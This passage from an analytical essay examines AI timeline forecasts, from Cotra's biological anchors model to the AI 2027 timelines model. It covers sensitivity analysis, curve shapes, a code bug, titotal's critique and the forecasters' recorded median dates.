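
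The match Alexander sees between 2030 and "the current vibes" is weaker support for the model than it seems. Crox replaced some of the old guesses with measurements, but he also replaced one guess about the requirement with another, and that change moved the date at least as much as the measurements did.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown estimated from six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They retrained each one until it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, and found that the newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet.

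Image classification turned out to be a poor guide to progress in frontier AI. Alexander cites later research that found a tenfold difference in the rate of algorithmic progress between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy ways to reduce the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier, while frontier AI still had a lot of room for improvement.

The one-line formula can separate the effect of this problem from that of Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than the study found. The study's 16-month halving time is a growth factor of about 1.7 a year. Using 1.7 in place of 1.3 shortens the 19.8 years to 16.5, so her adjustment added about three years. Going from 1.7 to the measured 3.0 removes another four and a half years, so more of the error came from the study than from her adjustment.

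In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn argued in 2022 that Cotra's rate of software progress was too low. He thought the software behind large language models was improving faster than the software behind image classifiers, and that her estimate left out much of a billion-dollar industry's work on getting more from each chip, including specialized processors, compilers and programming libraries. His best guess was that the compute needed would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which means efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. Even his aggressive setting reached only 2.0, which was still much too low, although he had the direction right and two more years of evidence than Cotra.

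Better evidence was available by 2023. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson cited a newer Epoch AI estimate that efficiency on the same image task was doubling every 10 months, and he suspected that progress on language models was faster still. Those rates would multiply efficiency by at least 2.3 a year, well above the factor of 1.3 that Alexander attributes to Davidson's model. Part of the gap may come from the model's design, in which algorithmic progress speeds up as research spending rises, but Davidson had evidence for a higher starting rate.

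Measurements haven't settled the growth rate either. The studies that Epoch AI cited for its GATE model imply growth by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year, lower than the 3.0 in Crox's comparison. If physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, crossing the 11 orders of magnitude takes 14 years at 1.7, 11.5 years at 2.5 and just under 11 years at 3.0.

### Was the model just Moore's law?

In 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, argued that a different input was the one that mattered. By Alexander's account, nostalgebraist argued that the biological anchors model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue, meaning here that computation would keep getting cheaper. If computation gets cheap enough, developers eventually meet any requirement for it, even the amount needed to repeat evolution.

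The programmer Dan Luu reported the numbers behind this argument the same year. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computation never became cheaper after 2025, and an 88% chance if it became free. Cotra's own settings gave 78%. Luu complained that Cotra had no deep expertise in computer hardware and had picked the input that controlled most of this range "out of thin air".

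Alexander answered that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is useful once a reader grants them. He also expected AI to arrive before Moore's law broke down. He credited nostalgebraist with the broader point that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress as an example.

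The two of them asked about different outputs. Cotra limits the total fall in the price of computation to a million-fold, which would be reached in 2070 at the pace she assumed. Luu notes that Cotra's report treats a 10,000-fold fall as the conservative case, which would be reached in 2053 at the same pace. Under either limit, prices are still falling at the model's median date of 2052, so choosing between them can't move the median. The limit does affect how much computation is available in 2100, and therefore the probability that nostalgebraist examined. A reviewer who tests only the median would miss the effect of the price limit. Testing only the probability by 2100 might lead a reviewer to overlook algorithmic progress, because each of Cotra's anchors caps its total gain.

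### Fixed values and false confidence

Hobbhahn argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress. He said both rates were uncertain and could change over time, so the model should have used distributions for them, as it did for the training requirement. He widened his own forecast by hand to compensate. Luu similarly objected that the model didn't carry the uncertainty in its inputs through to the result, so a builder could enter a doubtful number and get a fairly confident probability. He said this made him trust the result less than a plain guess, which is "at least honest about its uncertainty".

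Alexander suggests that if these inputs had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that they were crucial and put more probability on early dates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast of 2026. But distributions would have helped only if they were wide enough. Her halving times for the different anchors ranged from 2 to 3.5 years, and varying the halving time within that range changes the date for the 11-order gap by only about two years. Using the range of 13 to 36 months that Paul Christiano took from the older study of six fields would change it by five years. Even that range excludes the measured growth rate of 3.0, which corresponds to a halving every seven and a half months.

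The result of a sensitivity analysis therefore depends on what its builder considers plausible. One way around this is to ask how wrong an input would have to be to move the date by ten years, and then whether anyone has enough evidence to rule out an error that large. In 2020, the answer for algorithmic progress would have been an error of just under a factor of four, and the main evidence was one study of image classifiers.

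### An honest mistake with decades of room

Cotra had little data on the input that turned out to matter most, and she said so. That can explain why her date was late without assuming that she tuned the model.

Alexander notes that several smaller errors also pushed the forecast towards later dates. Tuning towards a late date would produce that pattern, but so would a general failure to foresee how much effort companies would put into AI. It could also be chance, since three independent errors would all fall in the same direction a quarter of the time. Commenters under his article argued over whether social pressure had shaped the forecast, but the inputs can't show whether it had.

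The sensitivity analysis shows that the model's builder had a wide choice of defensible inputs. Hobbhahn's post includes three sets: his aggressive version (median about 2032), his best guess within Cotra's framework (about 2036), and his attempt to allow for things the framework left out (about 2041). Cotra's own aggressive and conservative versions have medians of about 2040 and 2090. The five medians span nearly 60 years, and informed people published and gave reasons for each set of inputs. Both an honest builder and one set on a particular date could have found respectable inputs for almost any date in that range.

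### Changing several inputs at once

Testing one input at a time understates how far the date can move, because the effects of different inputs don't add up. In the one-line formula, correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward 7.8 years and correcting physical computation alone brings it forward 3.4, but correcting both brings it forward 9.1, not 11.2. Changes that delay the date have a combined effect larger than their sum. Making the requirement 10,000 times larger moves the date back 7.2 years, and lowering growth from 3.6 to 2.5 moves it back 7.9, but both together move it back 17.9, not 15.1.

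A reviewer can avoid the problem by running every combination of defensible values, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The table does this for two inputs, using three computation requirements close to Cotra's short, medium and long horizons, and four halving times for algorithmic progress. Every combination assumes that physical computation grows by a factor of 2.8 a year.

| Requirement | Halves every 36 months | Every 16 months | Every 13 months | Every 7.5 months (measured later) |
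|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2035 | 2032 | 2031 | 2029 |
| 10^34 FLOP | 2040 | 2036 | 2035 | 2032 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2048 | 2042 | 2041 | 2036 |

Without the last column, which nobody could have filled in from data in 2020, the dates run from 2031 to 2048. Changing one input at a time from the middle values, 10^34 and 16 months, gives a range of only 2032 to 2042. Different combinations of inputs can also give nearly the same date. A low requirement with slow algorithmic progress gives 2035, and so does a medium requirement with fast progress. Agreement between two models on a date is therefore weak evidence that either has the right inputs.

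Ten inputs with three values each give 59,049 combinations, which a computer can easily run for a model this simple. The reviewer can report the full range of dates, the share of combinations that give a date before, for example, 2035, and the input values that the early combinations have in common. That share isn't a probability, because the reviewer chose which values to include and some combinations are much more plausible than others. If the builder's published date is near the edge of the range, the builder should be able to explain why.

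Some combinations of inputs are also impossible. In Davidson's report, the gap between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to AI that can perform all tasks. He ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its distribution. Excluding the impossible pairs reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold.

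This was one reason the simulation gave a median of about three years for going from 20% to 100%, although setting every input to his best guess had given five. He then adjusted the results by eye for things the model left out. That barely changed the median, but lowered the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3 and raised the 90th from 12.5 to 20.

An input can also affect two outputs in opposite directions. When Davidson kept the difficulty of full automation fixed and shortened the transition from 20% to 100% automation by two years, full automation arrived three years later. With a shorter transition, AI that can speed up research appears later, so researchers do more of the work without it. Someone who tested that input only for its effect on the length of the transition could easily misjudge its effect on the date.

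Running every combination still tests only the inputs that the builder included. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* attributes much of the recent progress in AI to test-time compute, which is computation an AI uses while working on a problem rather than during training. It estimates that GPT-5 took less than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter across so many orders of magnitude. Neither Cotra's model nor the one-line formula has an input for it, so no choice of values could settle that disagreement. A reviewer would have to change the formula, including its assumption that effective compute grows by the same factor every year.

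## Testing the shape of the curve: the AI 2027 forecast of 2025

Assuming that effective compute grows by the same factor every year means choosing the shape of a curve. Choosing a different shape can change the forecast date more than any plausible change to the inputs. The best-documented example is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI company automates its programming in March 2027, and AI becomes superintelligent later that year.

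In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain why they found 2027 plausible for the arrival of a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Two months later titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model's formulas and code. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied immediately in a comment, then published a longer reply in December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

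### The two methods

The simpler method, time horizon extension, continues METR's trend until AI can do long enough tasks. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic set the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between 7 months over METR's whole record, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were often new to the code. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

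The forecasters then assigned probabilities to three possible shapes for the trend. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Finally, they added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release, and sped up the whole process to account for AI's help with research. That speedup applies to every run, so even the runs labeled exponential show faster than exponential growth in calendar time. After titotal objected to the label, the forecasters added a note explaining it.

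The method they preferred, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also built. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, and then how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, would separate that AI from a superhuman coder. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates:

| Gap still to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
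|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people weeks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Only the time horizon row is calculated, and its calculation also uses guessed inputs. Without that row, the remaining medians add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch.

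The time horizon extension model gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median date of 2027 for a superhuman coder. The benchmarks and gaps model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland settled on 2030, Jurkovic on 2028 and FutureSearch on 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes FutureSearch's later date to a different view of what building a superhuman coder would take.

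### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in words, without an equation, but it is easy to derive. Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T0, T0(1 − α), T0(1 − α)^2 and so on, and the first n of them together take

T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

With T0 at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months, and the tenth takes 1.7. As n increases, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed T0/α, which is 45 months. An infinite number of doublings fits into that time. Writing H0 for the starting horizon, the horizon after t months is

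H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − α))

For α = 0.1, k is about 6.6. If we count from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. After that the formula gives meaningless results, and when titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

T0/α depends on neither the starting time horizon nor the threshold. If a modeler started from a nanosecond and set the threshold at a trillion years, the curve would still reach it within 45 months.

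The next table shows how much depends on α. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold from 15 minutes takes about 10 doublings, and reaching Lifland's takes about 16. The figures are months from April 2025, before any adjustment for cost, unreleased models or AI's help with research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
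| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Raising α from 0.05 to 0.15 brings Lifland's date forward by almost two years and moves the date when the curve reaches infinity from late 2032 to late 2027. A higher α also makes the forecast less sensitive to the threshold. The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of about 80, which shifts the date by 28 months on the exponential curve, 8 months when α is 0.1, and 4 months when it is 0.15.

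The April model set α to 10% in every superexponential run, and titotal complained that the forecasters gave no range or justification for it. Lifland added a range in May, which moved the median by only a month. A range centered on 10% will usually give a median close to the one for 10%, so this small change doesn't show that α is unimportant. The table shows what happens when the center moves.

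### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

According to titotal, a Reddit user ran the simulation with an absurd starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Both results follow from the formulas. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes another 36 doublings, which add more than 13 years on an exponential curve. On the superexponential curve, they add 15 months to the time needed to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 8 months to the time needed to reach Lifland's. The peak of the forecast barely moves because it comes from the superexponential runs, while the median depends heavily on the other runs.

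The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It argued that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so the doubling time at a 15-minute horizon should be 4.5 months wherever the curve starts. If the curve starts at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling then takes about 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years, which is a much more sensible answer.

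The reply works, but it requires the starting horizon and the doubling time to change together, and the published code allowed users to change either one alone. The reply also leaves the threshold as unimportant as before. Lifland and Kokotajlo can accept that because they think a sufficiently capable AI really would have an infinite time horizon.

### The case for superexponential growth

The original forecast gave several reasons for expecting growth to speed up. One was that AI companies had been releasing models sooner after finishing them. But titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress. If a company held back an old model for seven months and a new one for one month, it finished the two models six months further apart than their release dates suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. They also agreed that the faster doubling since 2024 is weak evidence that growth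 will keep speeding up, because it could be a temporary jump or the start of a new, faster exponential.

Their December reply rests instead on two conceptual arguments, one of which METR had already made. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI that can do everything humans can, with at least 80% reliability, has an infinite 80% time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point before they do.

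The forecast had raised this argument in a footnote without fully endorsing it. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, so the horizon will be finite however good the AI is. By December the group thought this less likely, because an AI gets more time and computation on longer tasks and its success rate might therefore level off above 80% or even rise.

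The other argument is that longer tasks depend on different skills. Doubling task length from one minute to two mostly takes specialized knowledge, whereas doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Lifland expects these skills to carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings would need less effective compute.

This did not convince titotal. He pointed out that an amateur can often finish a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job needs someone with experience, and that AI developers have far fewer examples of long tasks to train on. He also calculated that the curve takes AI from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. He asked what could cause such a jump, since computing power, data and staff hardly change in five weeks and the model counts AI's help with research separately.

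The infinite-horizon argument seems sound to me if one accepts the definition, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, but thinks a sudden change is unlikely. Lifland's intuition is that the speedup becomes substantial at horizons between weeks and months, and he says the formula is probably too aggressive at short horizons.

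That concession makes a large difference to the date. Suppose growth is exponential until the time horizon reaches a 40-hour work week, and after that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold would then take 44 months instead of 29, almost as long as on the plain exponential curve. Reaching Lifland's would take 60 months instead of 37. In his May update, Lifland let the speedup begin at a later, randomly chosen horizon in many of the runs, which moved the median for time horizon extension five months later.

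### Eleven points and too many curves

METR's record had 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two curves to them. The first was the superexponential curve from the forecast, without the research speedup. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 0.39 years and an α of 0.084. The second curve, which he called "quadexp", also has three adjustable numbers, but it speeds up gradually and never reaches infinity.

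The fitted superexponential curve and quadexp matched the data about equally well, and both matched it better than the curves in the forecast did. By 2030, however, the fitted superexponential gives an infinite time horizon, while quadexp gives one of a few months. The fitted superexponential reaches Lifland's threshold in the second half of 2028, and quadexp reaches it in the middle of 2031.

He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and read off when each would reach the forecasters' thresholds:

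| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The forecast's superexponential curve, with research speedup | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

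He endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project replied that it agreed and that the section would have fit in on the project's own blog.

With so few points, a formula with many parameters, or adjustable numbers, can match the data closely and still be wrong outside it, which statisticians call overfitting. By titotal's count, a simplified version of the superexponential curve with the research speedup has six parameters, the full version has nine, and the benchmarks and gaps model adds about five more. METR's researchers had fitted nothing more complicated than an exponential, which titotal thought was the right choice.

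Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in a review of the critique that many of these parameters aren't free in that sense, because nobody chose them to match the past. I think he is right that "overfitting" is the wrong word, since Lifland and Jurkovic mostly set their numbers by judgment. But the shortage of data that makes overfitting easy also means that the data can't rule out a badly chosen curve, so we have to choose among these shapes using arguments like the ones about skills and infinite horizons.

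Even the growth rate, estimated from a couple of points, depends on the starting date. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. The doubling time is about 7 months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in line with the long-run trend. The AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about 4 months by measuring from the forecast's publication, though the dates it gives imply a little over 5.

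### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a model into the past to see whether it reproduces what happened. When titotal backcast the part of the model that covers AI's help with research, the result implied that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was the formula that connects the present speedup to the future one. Lifland's median was that AI multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. If x is the fraction of the progress already made between those two points, the published code calculated the multiplier as

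1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

whereas Lifland had meant to write

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

The published and intended versions both give 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway, the published version gives 3.06 and the intended one 1.87. Before the start, when x is negative, the published version falls below 1, which would mean that AI tools once slowed researchers down. The intended version approaches 1, as expected for a time when researchers had no useful AI.

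Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that this was a bug, and correcting it alone moved the median for time horizon extension later by nine months. They then collected six people's estimates of how much past models had sped up research, and the corrected formula's results were reasonably close to those estimates.

The correction also changed which curve fitted past time horizons better. In titotal's backcast, the exponential curve had looked decent and the superexponential one poor. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits well and the exponential one misses the earliest three points badly. Some of titotal's evidence against the superexponential shape was therefore evidence against the formula for research speedup. The authors don't claim much credit for the improved fit. They hadn't run the backcast before publishing and say they got lucky.

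The AI Futures Project also argues that backcasts shouldn't constrain a forecast very tightly, because METR's record combines three sets of tasks with different properties, the earliest measurements are doubtful, and a trend can change. Mowshowitz similarly didn't expect the superexponential curve to match the past, because he thought it describes something that will happen in the future. Both points are reasonable, but if a poor fit to the past can't count against a curve, a good fit can't count in its favor. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says that the data provide little evidence for superexponential growth compared with the conceptual arguments.

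### Published curves that did not enter the simulation

For the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to AI scores on RE-Bench. They counted a score of 1.5 as matching the best humans and assumed scores would level off at about 2. The fit predicted that AI would reach 1.5 sometime in 2026.

When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling as well, the fitted curve was already close to its maximum, well below 1.5. He didn't believe that result either, but used it to argue that nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will flatten out. The forecasters had written that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried values from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a guess about the ceiling was better than no fit, since METR's reference solutions already score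 1.0 and higher scores are clearly possible. They added a note that their claim about the ceiling making little difference held only within the range they had tested.

More seriously, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves and written into its code, instead of the fitted curve. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave one from August 2025 to November 2026. The fit gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027.

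titotal first called this a falsehood because he thought the forecasters had left the chosen dates out of their write-up. The dates were in a table, so he corrected the critique and apologized, though he still thought most readers would assume that the fit fed into the model. He also withdrew his claim that an AI able to do thousand-year tasks would have to be superintelligent, after readers pointed out that some existing software took thousands of person-years to write.

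Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out that the three forecasters' dates couldn't have differed if they had all come from the same fit, but they agreed that the text was unclear and changed it. Lifland also said he was "strongly in favor" of intuitive adjustments to a quantitative model, and he thought this fit showed too little uncertainty. I agree that forecasters should use relevant information that the curve leaves out. But the adjustment was large, and a reader who saw the fitted curve would have misjudged how much the data contributed. Lifland and Kokotajlo also conceded that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, and they dropped it from their next model.

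A graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed a rising curve through METR's data, had a similar problem. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the model. He had drawn a simplified version to illustrate the scenario, and a bug made it rise too fast in 2025. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, then cited new AI results as mild support for the forecast because they fell on the curve. The authors apologized for the bug and for not labeling the graph clearly. They added that the new results were above the model's actual central path, so a correct graph would have made their case look stronger.

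### How much of 2027 depends on the curve

In June 2025 Lifland said his updated models gave about a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027. Someone who was very confident that growth isn't inherently superexponential, but accepted the rest of the model, would still get more than 10%. Some of that remaining probability comes from AI's help with research, and some from runs that happen to draw a short doubling time or a low threshold.

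The weights on the different curve shapes also affect the median. Lifland originally gave superexponential growth 45%. If all those runs finished before any of the others, the overall median would fall about a ninth of the way into the exponential runs, among the fastest of them. A commenter on the critique noticed that widening the range of exponential doubling times would then make the median earlier, even though the modeler had only become less certain.

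The shape of the curve matters much less in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland trusted more. He expected AI to have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours by the time it matched the best humans on RE-Bench, and the next milestone required about 90 hours, only five doublings more. At his median of three months for the first doubling, all five take 15 months on an exponential curve and 12 on a superexponential one. The method avoids depending on the curve by stopping the extrapolation early and then using the forecasters' estimates of the remaining gaps. Most of those estimates could not be checked against any existing benchmark, so titotal thought this method was in many ways worse than the simpler one. Mowshowitz also doubted that the detailed gaps improved the forecast.

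Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique but disliked its tone, especially the word "bad" in its title. He agreed that the model left out a lot of uncertainty, that the 15-nanosecond test had revealed a real flaw and that the release-gap argument suggested slower growth. But he thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, which no forecast of AI could meet. He thought the criticisms changed how soon the scenario might happen without undermining the basic story. He considered 2027 entirely plausible, though his own median was substantially later.

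That verdict may be fair for most of the argument about *AI 2027*. But a timelines model is meant to estimate how soon advanced AI will arrive, and titotal's six curves gave dates from 2026 to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended their model as the least bad one available, but whether that defense succeeds depends on what one wants a model for.

### What a formula can do that an input can't

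The formula limits how far the inputs can move the date. On an exponential curve, raising the time-horizon threshold can delay the date without limit. On the 10% superexponential curve with a 4.5-month first doubling, no threshold gives a date later than the start of 2029. On titotal's curve that levels off at 10 hours, no higher threshold is ever reached.

This can make an ordinary sensitivity analysis misleading. The superexponential formula makes the starting horizon and the threshold almost irrelevant to the date, so a reviewer who varied them widely would see the date hardly move and might wrongly conclude that the forecast was robust. To find out how uncertain the date is, the reviewer would have to vary α and the first doubling time, or use another curve that fits the past equally well.

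Changing a formula can also move the forecast date, even when the inputs stay the same. When Lifland corrected the formula for the research speedup, he kept his multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, but the median still moved by nine months. A list of inputs like the one for the biological anchors report would be identical for both versions of the formula, so the problem showed up only in the backcast.

Agreement between forecasters can also come from the formula. On a plain exponential curve, Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds are reached more than two years apart. The time horizon extension method still gave both a median of 2027, partly because many of their runs used a curve that shrinks the gap to eight months.

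## Finding out whether the date came before the model

The *AI 2027* forecast gave dates close to the one in the scenario, partly because of the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic chose. Nobody can tell from the formulas whether they chose that curve because they already expected 2027. A reviewer can find out whether a model's builder had a date in mind beforehand, what the builder said about the date in earlier years, and whether the builder let the date move when someone found a mistake.

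### The scenario came first

In August 2026, Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that he wrote the first draft of the *AI 2027* scenario in early 2024, over a year before publication. The draft's timing roughly matched the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Kokotajlo, the lead author, held at the time. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

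METR hadn't yet published its time horizons, so Kokotajlo couldn't extend their trend. By Lifland's account, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, in which it has to notice its own mistakes, break the problem down and change approach when it gets stuck. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of training might be enough. Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI would reach the top score much later than 2027 if the trend continued.

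The team made its numerical forecast of the date near the end of its work on the scenario. Moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Lifland told the interviewer that the forecasts of the date and of the later move to superintelligence were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". But the team did much of its forecast of computing power early and put it straight into the scenario, and its work on superintelligence helped space out the milestones.

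So the year in the title came from Kokotajlo's judgment, not from the model. That doesn't mean anyone tuned the model to match. Lifland specialized in the forecast towards the end of the project, and in mid-2024 his own median for AGI was 2035. Someone who tunes a model to his own belief doesn't usually get a date years earlier than he expected. But Lifland had other reasons to be comfortable with an early date, including a lead author who expected one and a long scenario that would have been hard to shift to later dates.

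He explains two of the inputs without mentioning a date, but someone who had leaned towards a date without noticing would give the same explanations. He thought growth in time horizons was probably superexponential, but he wasn't sure the data supported this and knew that others disagreed, so he gave it the same weight as exponential growth. He made each doubling 10% shorter than the last because that seemed roughly reasonable.

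In June 2025 a reader of titotal's critique complained that the forecasters had fine-tuned the technical details to support their intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

For the group's next model he was more careful with at least one input. He wrote down how hard he thought it would be for AI to get from one task length to another, without looking at what curve those estimates implied, and then found the curve that best fit them. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but uneasily, because his belief that growth will eventually be superexponential hardly depends on it. Working in this order stops a builder from adjusting the curve after seeing it, but it is less effective when the builder already knows that easier doublings mean an earlier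 date.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could draw a curve that fits the past just as well but reaches infinity in 2045, and be equally entitled to that answer. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now. He expects it to last until forecasters broadly agree on which trend to extend and what level of it would amount to full automation.

### Eight years of recorded medians

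A model builder's earlier statements are better evidence than the builder's memory of what influenced the model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI as far back as 2018, many with quotations from the time. The group compiled the list after newspapers reported that it had delayed its forecast. Some articles made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the year the group had previously considered most likely with a new median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

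These are the main changes, with the reasons the two forecasters gave:

| Forecaster | Change in median | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2050 to 2030 | During 2020 | Cotra's model, by his later account |
| Kokotajlo | 2029 to 2027 | Late 2022 | None, but he had just joined OpenAI |
| Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | February 2025 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
| Kokotajlo | 2028 to the end of 2030 | April 2025 to January 2026 | Slower progress than in the scenario, then the AI Futures Model |
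| Lifland | 2060 to 2050 | By July 2022 | Faster progress than expected on two benchmarks |
| Lifland | 2050 to 2038 | By January 2024 | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 revision |
| Lifland | 2038 to 2035 | By mid-2024 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | By December 2024 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | April 2025 | The finished model |
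| Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | July 2025 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | November 2025 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |

Lifland's median fell by 25 years before he had a model of his own. Then he worked on two models over about a year and a half, and his median went from 2035 to 2031 and back to 2035. One explanation is that he believed the first model until he and others found errors in it. Another is that he was never comfortable with the early date and kept looking for faults until his median returned to 2035. The second explanation doesn't fit the drop to 2031 well, since a forecaster protecting a belief in 2035 would have had little reason to move four years earlier because of a rough model he was still building.

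The February 2025 change in Kokotajlo's median also counts against simple tuning. Two months before publishing a scenario set in 2027, he moved his own median later, to 2028, and gave the argument from the forecasters' model as the main reason. In the same statement, he said the argument probably convinced him because events had already shaped his intuitions. One was the slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. This relation between belief and model is more complicated than critics or defenders usually describe.

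### Kokotajlo and Cotra's spreadsheet

Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo claimed that Cotra's spreadsheet had changed his intuitions and not the other way round. The list also gives some way to check that claim.

In early 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, from which the group infers a median of around 2050. Cotra posted her draft in September. By November Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by 2030. If he chose his values to reach a date he already believed, he must have come to believe it only a few months earlier.

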